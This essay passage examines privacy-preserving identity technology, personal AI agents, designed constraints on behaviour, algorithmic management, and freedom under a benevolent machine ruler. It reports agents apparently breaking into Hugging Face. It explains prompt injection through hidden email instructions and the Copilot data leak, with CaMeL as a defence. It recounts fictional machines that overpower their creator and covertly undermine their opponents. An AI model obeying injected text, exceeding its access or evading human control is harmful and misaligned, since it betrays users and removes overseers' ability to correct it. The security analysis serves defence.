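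The distribution centre might give strong solvents only to adults. Anna's phone could hold a credential containing her date of birth and a government signature. It would prove that the credential is validly signed and that the date is at least 18 years ago, without sending either the date or the signature. Each signature is unique, so sending it would let the centre link her visits. The same technique can limit how many items people take. Anna's phone could derive ten numbers a month from a secret in her credential and prove, each time she takes something, that it is showing one of the ten. To take an eleventh item that month, she would have to repeat a number.

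The European Union is now trying to bring such proofs into everyday use. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* provides a specification and a sample app that member states can adapt, so that people can prove to a website that they are old enough without giving their name or date of birth. In April 2026, the Commission described the app as technically ready. Zero-knowledge proofs were then ready to activate on Android phones but not on iPhones, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*.

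iPhone users would instead get a batch of credentials and use each one once. Two websites could not match a visitor by comparing her credentials, because each would have received a different one. But EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, from a network of European digital rights groups, points out that every credential still contains details such as its signature and time of issue, which the issuer can recognise. If the issuer and the websites cooperated, or a government made them, they could trace her from site to site.

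EDRi also complained that the blueprint recommended zero-knowledge proofs without requiring them. In August 2026 the Commission made them mandatory but kept the plain credential as a fallback. This is a real improvement if phones and websites rarely use the fallback. Seven countries, including France, Italy and Spain, are piloting the system this year.

EU member states have to offer a digital identity wallet, an app for identity cards, driving licences and other documents, by 24 December 2026. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Abellán Álvarez and co-authors at the University of Luxembourg analysed the wallet's design and found that its credential formats could let others link or identify users, a risk that zero-knowledge proofs could reduce.

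The mathematics is probably not holding Europe back. Google released its software for such proofs as open source in July 2025 (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* says people in Dutch healthcare, government and education already use proofs from the Yivi wallet every day. Yivi is promoting its own product, but this suggests governments could have had the stronger method sooner if they had insisted on it.

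### Work done on the user's own phone

The centre can't misuse information that never leaves Anna's phone. The phone could record what her household takes, predict the household's needs for next week and send only the prediction, as one masked number in a total. Similarly, when the Commission's sample app compares a video selfie with a passport photograph, the phone does the matching and sends no data to an outside server.

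This protects Anna only as long as her phone's software serves her interests rather than someone else's. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage, and that the company would report users with enough matches. Security researchers objected that governments could demand that other images be added to the list, and Apple dropped the plan the following year.

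Anna could also change the software on her phone, so the centre can't rely on the phone to enforce a limit on her. The centre needs tokens or proofs that she can't forge.

The methods work well together. Anna's phone would predict what she needs and add it to a masked total, collect blind-signed tokens once a month, and prove her age if she wanted solvents. The centre would add random errors to any figures before putting them online. Its operators could then keep the shelves full and enforce the limit, and the only names in their files would be those of people who had collected the month's tokens.

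### What cryptography cannot hide

A camera above the coats would make these precautions pointless, because it would film Anna's face as her phone presented its nameless token. Most sensors in a building record something about the people in it, but designers can choose less revealing ones. A scale under the shelf can detect that someone has taken a coat without recording who took it. Instead of giving her address for a delivery, Anna could collect the parcel from a locker that opens for a token.

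People in small groups are harder to keep anonymous. In a village with one wheelchair user, a request for wheelchair tyres identifies him, whatever details the system leaves out. Operators often withhold small numbers, but readers can sometimes calculate them from the published ones. If a town reports that 212 people take a certain drug, and its figures for every street but one add up to 209, then three people on the last street take it. A centre that publishes an exact count of five people cannot also hide whether each of them is included. It has to serve some small groups by asking them, with their consent, what they need and keeping their answers private.

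Combining datasets can identify people in large groups too. In the 1990s Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and used date of birth, sex and postcode to pick out the records of the governor, William Weld. Times and places are even more revealing. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users. Fresco's plan would hold the centre's and the buses' records in one connected system. If those records included the time of every visit and journey, together they could identify many of the people who used untraceable tokens.

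### Promises that operators can take back

Singapore's government promised in 2020 to use data from its Covid app, TraceTogether, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations, and they had already done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament limited such use to serious crimes.

The rules for the European systems are already changing. *Five problems the Commission must fix in the EU Wallet*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, notes that the law requires a design that prevents tracking, but the Commission's detailed rules refer only to "hindering" it. EDRi warns that once the system exists, governments could revoke the promise of privacy overnight. It reports that Belgium is considering requiring people to give their legal identity before they use social media, and that Austria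 is considering the same for video platforms.

The uses of digital identification are also growing. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports a proposal to extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services. *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) reports that German experts told their parliament the digital wallet could lead to over-identification. If customers can identify themselves with one tap, shops that never asked for names have little reason not to start.

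Blind signatures protect past users if the rules change. A new government could demand identity cards at the distribution centre from tomorrow, but it could not find out from last year's tokens who took what, because the centre never had that information. An operator who records names and promises not to look at them can break that promise for every past visit.

People also need a way to check that the system they are using is the one they were promised, and this is easier with some methods than with others. With blind signatures, Anna's own phone does the blinding, so she mainly needs trustworthy software on the phone. The centre could still recognise her tokens when she spent them if it had signed them with a secret number that it used for nobody else. Her phone can detect this by checking that the centre has given everyone the same public numbers.

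Differential privacy is harder to check from outside. If the centre reports that 4,003 households took bread, nobody can tell from the figure whether it contains a random error. An auditor would have to inspect the program and confirm that the centre's computers were running it. EDRi found that Denmark's age-verification app includes secret code even in the part that runs on people's phones, and that the law lets governments withhold some of the wallet code on their own servers if they can justify it. Apple offers a better model with the servers that handle some of its AI requests. It publishes the software for researchers to examine, and its phones send data only to servers that can show they are running a published version. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, but outsiders have a fair chance of catching a false promise.

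### Assistants that need access to everything

People might send an AI agent to the distribution centre instead of going themselves. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an always-on personal agent, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with its own agents, called Dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that a Dot can arrange travel and schedule meetings. In *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI*, Wright (2026) thought the Dots' cuddly avatars seemed designed to offset the reputation OpenAI's agents had earned by breaking into Hugging Face.

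A Dot is a delegate that is only as useful as its access allows, although OpenAI's *Introducing dots* uses the heading "Dots are an extension of you", which is close to what Fresco promised about machines. To book a trip to a wedding, a Dot needs the invitation in Anna's mail, the free days in her calendar and a payment account. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Much of this information therefore ends up on machines that OpenAI runs.

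Using a personal agent largely defeats the purpose of untraceable tokens. If Anna's agent fetches her bread, the distribution centre doesn't know who she is, but the company behind the agent can know who she is, what she ate and whom she wrote to that morning. Chaum wanted to make it impossible for any organisation to connect a person's separate dealings, but an agent is useful because it connects them.

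Critics had described the danger before either product appeared. In March 2025 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that an agent that could find a concert, book it and tell the user's friends would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages, and would almost certainly process that data in the cloud. Signal promotes itself on privacy, but OpenAI's own description of Dots largely supports her claim.

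Security researchers worry more about outsiders. A language model processes its user's instructions and everybody else's text the same way, so an agent may carry out an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that handles someone's mail has all three. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

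OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes defences including a protected workspace for each agent, rules that users can write themselves and a separate check before the agent acts. Since 2 December, Dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords, once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model doesn't see passwords stored in the password manager 1Password. But the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its cookies, so a stranger who redirected it during that time would not need the password. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

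A stricter design limits what an agent can do after it has read a stranger's text. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, described CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone. A second model reads the emails and web pages but can't act, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and where it may go. An email could still give the second model a false date for the wedding, but it could not add a step that sent Anna's bank statement to a stranger. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Many people would accept that loss for an agent with access to their bank account.

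CaMeL protects Anna from strangers but not from the company that runs her agent. To avoid relying on that company, she could run an open model on a computer at home, though it would be some months behind the best models. Her mail and calendar would stay in the house, and the agent could collect and spend her tokens without giving anyone her name. The agent would still need protection against hidden instructions, and she would have to install the updates herself or find a neighbour she trusted to do it.

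## How technology can govern people without giving orders

If a distribution centre released one item per token and Anna had ten tokens a month, she could not get an eleventh item. The centre would govern her without identifying or watching her, and nobody would order her to stop at ten or fine her for taking more.

Governing people means determining what they may or can do, and traffic control shows three ways to do it. A police officer who waves a driver down gives a command. A speed limit is a rule that applies to everyone, but each driver decides whether to obey it. A speed bump is part of the surroundings, and it slows even drivers who haven't read the sign or who disagree with it. Fresco thought well-designed surroundings could do most of what laws do now.

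### Designing out the law

In Fresco's view, laws punish people after the damage is done and leave its causes in place, whereas a humane society "designs out" the need for laws. His best example is the elevator, which needs no law against crashing because passengers can't crash it. Fresco pointed out that car accidents killed about 43,000 Americans in 2005, and asked how many people had ever died in a collision between elevators.

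Road design can control how people drive without giving them orders. Since the late 1990s, Sweden has run steel cables down the middle of many rural roads to keep drivers who drift across from hitting oncoming traffic. Deaths on those roads fell by roughly three-quarters. The cables also stop drivers from overtaking wherever they like, but few people would accept more deaths to get that freedom back.

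The plan for theft is less complete. The Venus Project reasoned that free access to goods would eliminate theft, since nobody needs to steal a coat they can take from a shelf. Free access would probably end most shoplifting, but people also steal things that no factory can replace, such as a painting or a rival's research notes. Other crimes, such as domestic violence, are not attempts to get goods at all. The organisation expected most crime to disappear once people had what they needed and a better education, and its only answer to the rest was more design.

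Design also takes away the chance to break a rule and justify it afterwards, which people have under a law. A man whose wife is in labour can drive to the hospital at 70 miles an hour where the limit is 55, then explain himself to a police officer or a judge, who may well let him off. If his car can't exceed 55, he doesn't have that option. Its designers could add an emergency button, but they would then be writing a law, because they would have to say what counts as an emergency and what happens to people who press the button without one.

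### The car that takes four children to lift

Fresco wanted to design behaviour as well as traffic. In his school, children learn to cooperate by building a small motor vehicle that is deliberately too heavy for one child to lift, so four have to lift it while two others attach the wheels. They get exercise by rowing and climbing to a craft shop they enjoy, which is on a hilltop in the middle of a lake. He described the method as "designing an environment that produces that desired behavior".

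A teacher could make a rule that the children must help one another. A girl who disliked the rule could argue with it, or break it and take the consequences. If the car is too heavy to lift alone, she has no rule to dispute. She may think cars are just heavy and never learn that an adult wanted her to cooperate. The design also gives the other children a power that Fresco did not mention. A boy whom nobody likes can't finish his car until three classmates agree to lift it with him, and he has no rule to appeal to if they refuse.

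Fresco objected to hidden influence when other people used it. A page earlier, he complained that the media in a money economy shape people's beliefs by a method "so successful we don't even recognize or feel the manipulation." He would reply that surroundings always shape children, so it is better for kind people to plan them than to leave the job to advertisers. This is a serious reply, because no classroom is neutral, and most parents arrange their homes to encourage some habits and prevent others. But parents usually expect to explain their choices as the child grows up. Fresco applied the same principle to adults without saying when the designers would explain their choices to them.

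### Bridges, moulding machines and tomatoes

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1986, first published in 1980) is the best-known case for treating objects as a form of government. Its first detailed example is the road bridges of Long Island, some of which leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who built New York's parks and highways for decades, had about 200 of them built over his parkways. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses kept the bridges low so that buses could not pass, which would make it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, to reach his showpiece park at Jones Beach.

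The story may not be true. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two conversations Caro had about half a century after the event. American parkways generally barred buses and trucks, so Moses had little reason to pay for higher bridges. People could also reach the beaches by other roads, and Open!'s *Politics of Things* mentions bus timetables that show this.

In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella, who also had doubts, measured the bridges. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) quotes his results. The 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway had an average clearance of 2.73 metres, compared with 2.94 to 3.13 metres on three other parkways of the period. Campanella concluded that Caro's source was probably right. But a bus of the height Winner gives, twelve feet (3.66 metres), would not have fitted under the average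 bridge on any of the four roads.

Caro's source was Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers. As Caro recalled it, Shapiro's explanation for both the ban and the bridges was that a later government could always change the legislation against buses, whereas a bridge is very hard to tear down. Whatever Moses intended, Shapiro was right that bridges are harder to undo. A council can repeal a ban in an evening, but raising 200 bridges would take years and a great deal of money.

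Winner's argument does not depend on the Moses example. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago factory so that he could replace its skilled moulders and destroy their union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time the union had been destroyed.

Surroundings can also govern people when nobody means them to. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in one pass. It cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner found no sign that this was a plot. Similarly, architects built steps everywhere without thinking about wheelchair users, and so kept them out of public life without anyone planning it. If such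 harm needs no bad intention, the good intentions of Fresco's engineers would not be enough to prevent it.

### Code as law

Software is a much more flexible building material than concrete. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the law professor Lessig (2000) argued that code regulates life online as laws do elsewhere. The internet's basic protocols carried data without checking what it was or who had sent it. This protected free speech more effectively than many constitutions, but it also protected criminals. Lessig warned that this design could change. Companies were already adding ways to identify users, which could be designed to confirm a single fact, such as that a user is an adult, or to reveal everything on their ID card. The European dispute over age checks is about the same choice.

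Lessig was writing against people who wanted to leave the internet alone because they thought freedom meant freedom from government. He replied that "when government steps aside, it's not as if nothing takes its place." Programmers and whoever pays them take its place. His reply applies equally to the Venus Project, which asked whether people could "grow beyond thinking that 'someone' has to make decisions for us", because someone still decides how heavy the children's car will be.

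### What people lose when they can't disobey

Shortly before Christmas 2018, somebody reported a drone near London's Gatwick airport, and the airport closed for two days. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, the legal scholar Brownsword (2019) used the incident to distinguish two responses. The British government changed the rules by widening the no-fly zone around airports and giving the police new powers. Other people wanted a technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone there. Brownsword calls this second approach technological management, because it controls what people can do rather than setting rules about what they ought to do.

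The difference between law and technological management matters because law assumes that people can understand a command and act on it. Lawmakers must therefore publish laws that are clear, consistent and possible to obey. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, observes that it would be silly to command the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October, because trees can neither understand a command nor change what they do in response. An engineer who builds a barrier need not assume anything about the people it stops, because it would stop cattle in the same way. Lucy concludes that a move from law to technological management would reduce human agency in the world.

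People have often used their ability to disobey for good. In February 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed when the staff refused to serve them. Thousands of others copied them, and the shop began serving Black customers at the counter that July. If the door had recognised the students and stayed locked, they could not have held the sit-in, and newspapers would have had much less to photograph.

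But Lucy's conclusion is too general. Taking away one option can create many others. A blind woman who can't drive would gain far more from cars that never collide than she would lose by being unable to speed. Laws also remove options, since a prison sentence takes away nearly all of them. Police officers may also enforce a law against some people more than others, whereas a speed bump affects every driver the same way. People can protest against their surroundings, too. In July 1978 disabled activists in Denver blocked two city buses overnight because wheelchair users couldn't board them, and the city later fitted lifts.

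DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used to block its drones from taking off in many restricted areas. In January 2025 it replaced the blocks with warnings in the United States and left pilots to decide whether to fly. Nobody voted on the blocks or on their removal. Brownsword's *Law, Technology and Society* notes that regulators, including private ones, differ in how much openness and debate precede such decisions.

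### A test for designed constraints

Three questions bring out how deeply a constraint governs someone:

- Can she see it, and see that somebody chose it?
- Can she refuse it without a serious loss?
- Can she get it changed?

| Constraint | See it? | Refuse it? | Get it changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Yes | Yes, at the risk of a fine | Yes, through the council |
| Speed bump | Yes | Only by taking another road | Yes, through the council |
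| Low parkway bridge | The bridge, but perhaps not the purpose | By car or by another route | Only at great expense |
| Fresco's schoolroom car | Perhaps not | Yes, by doing something else | Only if the teachers agree |
| Fresco's plan for a city's hospitals | Partly, since the data would be public | Only by moving away | Unclear, if "no one" decides |

A constraint can fail all three questions and still be good. A toddler can't understand, refuse or change the childproof cap on a bottle of pills, but her parents can. The answers matter most when a constraint affects a large part of adults' lives, as the allocation of homes and hospitals would. Fresco's plan does worse on the last question than an ordinary town hall, because a resident with a complaint would have no official to take it to.

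### Chile's attempt to build autonomy in

The British management theorist Stafford Beer tried to build some of these protections into the running of a national economy. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at Chile's state development agency, wrote to him for help. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising companies faster than it could find people to manage them. Beer arrived that November to work on the project that became known as Cybersyn.

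Like Fresco, Beer took the nervous system as his model, but he drew a different lesson from it. A body doesn't refer every movement to the conscious brain. He described an organisation as nested levels, each of which should run its own affairs. In Chile these levels were the plant or enterprise, the branch of industry, the broader sector, and the state agency on top. A higher level was to step in only when the one below could not cope.

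Engineers drew a diagram of each plant and picked about ten indicators, such as output, stocks of raw material and the share of workers absent. The indicators described the plant and did not name anyone who worked there. Each had three values. Suppose a mill makes 60 tonnes of cloth a month, could make 80 with its present equipment and supplies, and could make 100 if someone removed its bottlenecks. Then

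$$\text{productivity} = \frac{60}{80} = 0.75, \qquad \text{latency} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.8,$$

and its overall performance is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. A low first figure suggests a problem that the mill can deal with itself, while a low second figure suggests that it needs investment. Officials could compare a mill with a mine without knowing the details of either.

The plants sent their figures by telex, a network of typewriters linked by wire, to a computer in Santiago. If a program found that a change was more than ordinary fluctuation, it warned the plant, which had a set time to fix the problem. The next level of management heard about it only if the plant failed. A plant manager knew of this constraint and could keep his superiors from getting involved by solving the problem in time.

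The telex network was the most useful part. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to bring the government down, and shopkeepers and many professionals joined them. Flores and his colleagues set up a command centre, where officials learned from some 2,000 messages a day which places were short of food or fuel and which trucks were still running. This helped the government keep essential supplies moving, though the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The network was supposed to protect the autonomy of factories, but it also weakened the strikers by helping officials manage without them.

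In January 1973 The Observer in London reported on the project under the headline "Chile run by computer" and raised fears of "Big Brother" tactics. A Chilean opposition magazine soon claimed that the government was controlling people by computer. Both greatly exaggerated what the system could do. Its futuristic operations room, with seven swivel chairs facing wall screens, was a prototype that never came into regular use.

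The historian Eden Medina, who interviewed many of the participants for *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), found that the system fell well short of its design. By May 1973 it included about 27% of the nationalised enterprises to some degree. Its warnings often came late, and one cement factory received an alert about a coal shortage several days after its manager had dealt with it. Beer had wanted workers to help model their own plants because they knew the plants best, but engineers mostly consulted managers and technicians. Medina also showed that the factories' autonomy depended on the organisation around the computers as much as on the technology. A government could have chosen to send every warning straight to the top.

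Soldiers overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and the new regime abandoned Cybersyn before it had run fully for long enough to show whether Beer's safeguards would have lasted. The project does show that a designer can build local autonomy into the way warnings are passed on, which Fresco, who hoped for centralised decision-making, never attempted.

### Managers made of software

Beer's indicators tracked whole factories, but many employers now use software to direct individual workers. This algorithmic management includes programs that assign tasks, set the pace of work and rate performance. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six member countries. Among the firms surveyed, 90% of the American ones, 79% of the European ones and 40% of the Japanese ones used at least one such tool.

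These figures count any program that schedules shifts, so they don't mean that software runs 90% of American firms. Most of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about them. About 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not easily follow the software's reasoning. If managers can't follow it, the people they manage probably can't either. A later survey of about 70,000 workers by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in October 2025, found that digital systems recorded the working hours of more than a third of them.

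Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had asked the company for their data. After Uber began to vary fares and pay by algorithm in 2023, average hourly earnings before costs fell from about £22 to about £19. Uber disputed the findings. Drivers can see the price of each trip and decline it, but they can't see how the app set that price or whether another driver would have got more.

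Cox is right that free goods weaken an employer's power over workers, so in a resource-based economy she could switch off the app and go fishing. It would be harder for her to refuse the system that allocated her food and home.

### People who are supposed to check the machine

Governments usually answer such worries by promising that a person will make the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. They follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and seldom recognize whether the advice is good. He argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame for its errors to the official overseeing it.

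From 2014, for example, Poland's job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Unemployed people could not see how the program scored their answers. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year.

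Newer experiments mostly support Green. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre reported on about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) studied a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk scores for some people under arrest but not for others. Seeing the scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. But the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, so the results don't support removing people from these decisions. They suggest that a person who decides independently may be more valuable than one who checks a machine's answer.

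Green would require an agency that wanted to use an algorithm to first justify it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. This would give people a chance to change a constraint while it is still easy to change, which in Moses's case would have been before construction began.

### What European law now requires

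The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025, for companies as well as governments. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A city could not move a woman down the housing list for arguing with a librarian, but it could still rank her by how long she had waited. The Act also forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines for breaking these bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

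Its rules for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, managing workers and granting public benefits, were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2027. The rules will require a human overseer who can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and who knows about the tendency to trust machines too much. Green's evidence suggests that knowing about this tendency may not be enough to prevent it.

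The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires platforms to explain which automated systems they use and what those systems take into account. Only a human may suspend a worker's account or end her contract. She can demand written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform must answer her request within two weeks. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, or use data to predict whether they will join a union.

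These provisions help workers see a constraint and get it changed. They do less to help workers refuse it, since a courier who needs the money still has to accept the jobs the app offers. They also cover only platform work. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers. For now, a courier whose country has implemented the directive has a clearer right to a human decision than a warehouse worker whose shifts and targets come from similar software.

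## Whether people could be free under a benevolent machine ruler

A courier's right to a human decision is plainly useful when the software treats her badly. It is harder to say why she should want a human decision if the software treated her well, paid her generously and made fewer mistakes than any manager. Most fears about machines in charge are that they would be cruel or incompetent, or would serve somebody else. Suppose the machines had none of these faults, and people lived as comfortably as the contented Labradors in Musk's comparison.

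### Two ideas of freedom

In a 1958 lecture, the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty, which a person has to the extent that nobody interferes with what she does. Berlin acknowledged that a liberal-minded despot could therefore allow his subjects a great deal of it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived the idea of republican freedom, so called because it goes back to the Roman Republic. He told the online magazine Persuasion that, for the Romans, having a boss or master made a person unfree. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes a free person as one who can make a standard range of choices, with the protection of the law, whatever other people wish. A slave lacks this freedom no matter how much latitude the master gives.

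Pettit's modern example is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Ethics Matters' *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status* presents a version in which her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do whatever she likes, though in Ibsen's play he forbids her to eat macaroons. Nobody interferes with this Nora, so she is free by Berlin's standard. But the law and custom of the time let Torvald overrule her, so she can do as she likes only while he allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with her at will, whether or not it ever does.

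Berlin thought every law takes away some liberty, though the loss may be worth it, while Pettit thinks a law that citizens control does not dominate them. *Digital Domination* (2025), which argues for judging AI by Pettit's republican idea of freedom, points out that freedom in this sense requires more than an absence of interference but is compatible with some interference.

Empowerment, the measure in bits, is closer to Berlin's idea. Unlike the woman whose machine kept her at home on Saturday, Nora can reach as many outcomes as her neighbours can. The measure does not include Torvald's power to change this tomorrow.

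### The kindly master

The case against a benevolent machine ruler has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who depends on a more powerful party's goodwill is unfree, even if that party never interferes.
2. People under a machine ruler they could not remove would depend on its goodwill.
3. So they would be unfree.

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) examines a version of this argument that the philosopher Robert Sparrow published in 2023. Sparrow concluded that people should not want even a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

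Berlin's followers can resist the first premise by appealing to probability. If a landlord is so kind that he will almost certainly never evict his tenant, they can say that she is almost as free as a homeowner. But the risk may be low partly because she laughs at his jokes and never complains about the damp. Pettit's "eyeball test" is meant to detect such deference. Free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and the tenant may not dare to. The test is a weaker objection to a machine that would treat her equally well however rude she was to it.

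Another objection is that the first premise proves too much. Any dozen neighbours could together burn down someone's house, so by this standard everybody is always unfree. Republicans can answer that scattered neighbours do not form a single agent with a will, and that the police would try to stop them. This is a fair answer about neighbours, but neither point would exempt a machine ruler, which would already be organised and would do the policing itself.

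*Domination and Freedom* takes a middle position, that a benevolent master leaves the quantity of a slave's freedom unchanged but affects its quality. This seems right about Nora, who can do as much as a woman with no husband, but only with her husband's permission. The premise is therefore more convincing if "unfree" means that her freedom is defective, rather than that she has none.

The second premise would fail if people had real control over the machine, which they might have if it asked them what they wanted and did it. Sparrow replied that citizens must also be able to overthrow their government, and he doubted that anyone could overthrow a superintelligent AI. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts such a machine with a central bank. Legislators can safely leave interest rates to the bank because they can check its work and change its mandate. The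 paper argues that people can reform an institution that dominates them, but that if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, there is no institution to reform and it is unclear what contesting a decision would mean. This is a strong argument about a machine far more capable than people, but it does not apply to the software that scores benefit claims today, because a court with jurisdiction can order an agency to stop using it.

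Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the machine. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere at will, and nobody could remove him, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God does not exist. The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin drew much the same conclusion in the nineteenth century, but Luck expects most people who would like there to be a God to reject it. He suggests that they should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something can still stop them from doing great wrong. In his example, technology from a friendly AI makes humanity decadent, and people decide to protect their luxuries by destroying every civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, so Luck thinks it would be better to have one that could step in.

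Luck supports this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have the power to dominate their children, because removing that power would deprive children of the close care they need. But children grow up, and a court can take a child away from a cruel parent. Luck's example shows that someone should be able to prevent an atrocity, but not that it should be a ruler whom nobody can remove, since courts and allied armies have stopped atrocities under rules that people could change. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

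### A ruler that cannot act at will

Domination requires the power to interfere with others at will, so a machine that could not choose to do harm might not dominate anyone, any more than a locked gate does. Sparrow doubted that anything with such fixed limits on its desires would count as an intelligent agent. Luck answers that nobody considers a decent person less of an agent because he cannot bring himself to want to torture a child for fun.

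Jack Williamson imagined a machine of this kind in his story "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction (1947). Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival firm from another planet arrives with sleek black "humanoids", whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service. Underhill refuses, and a humanoid tells him, "You have no choice, really." The humanoids hardly need force at first, because his customers want them, the bank calls in his loans, and his wife is delighted with how they do her hair and cook dinner.

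In "With Folded Hands", the humanoids rebuild Underhill's house with doors that only they can open, and they plan to do all the driving because it is too dangerous for people. Underhill later learns that on planets where their service is complete, they forbid science and most active sports, ration alcohol, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, wanted to end war and poverty, and he protected their Prime Directive so well from human meddling that he could not change it himself. He had also ordered them never to touch him or come near him unless he asked. They obeyed until he tried to change the directive, and then they overpowered him. By the end of the story they have operated on him too, and Underhill hurriedly assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy.

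The humanoids do not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because they never act on a whim. They cannot intend harm, yet people under them are much worse off than Nora because the interference never stops. Taking away a ruler's discretion therefore protects people only if its makers have written exactly the right rule, and it also leaves the ruler unable to admit that the rule is wrong. Sledge's rule would have been suitable for small children. Williamson, quoted in Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults tried to protect him from everything hazardous.

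### Steering that nobody notices

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story in which the machines forbid nothing. It is set in 2052, when supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy. They have ended famine and unemployment (Deseret News, 2026). Then small faults appear. A steel company produces too much, and a canal falls behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he considers banning the society.

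The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the faults are deliberate. The Machines know who opposes them and make these people lose a little influence, perhaps through a demotion or a lost contract. They are "quietly taking care of the only elements left that threaten them", a line quoted in LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict*. They do this to protect humanity, which would suffer if anyone destroyed them. Byerley is appalled that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of economic and social forces they did not understand. She says the Machines now understand those forces and are looking after people.

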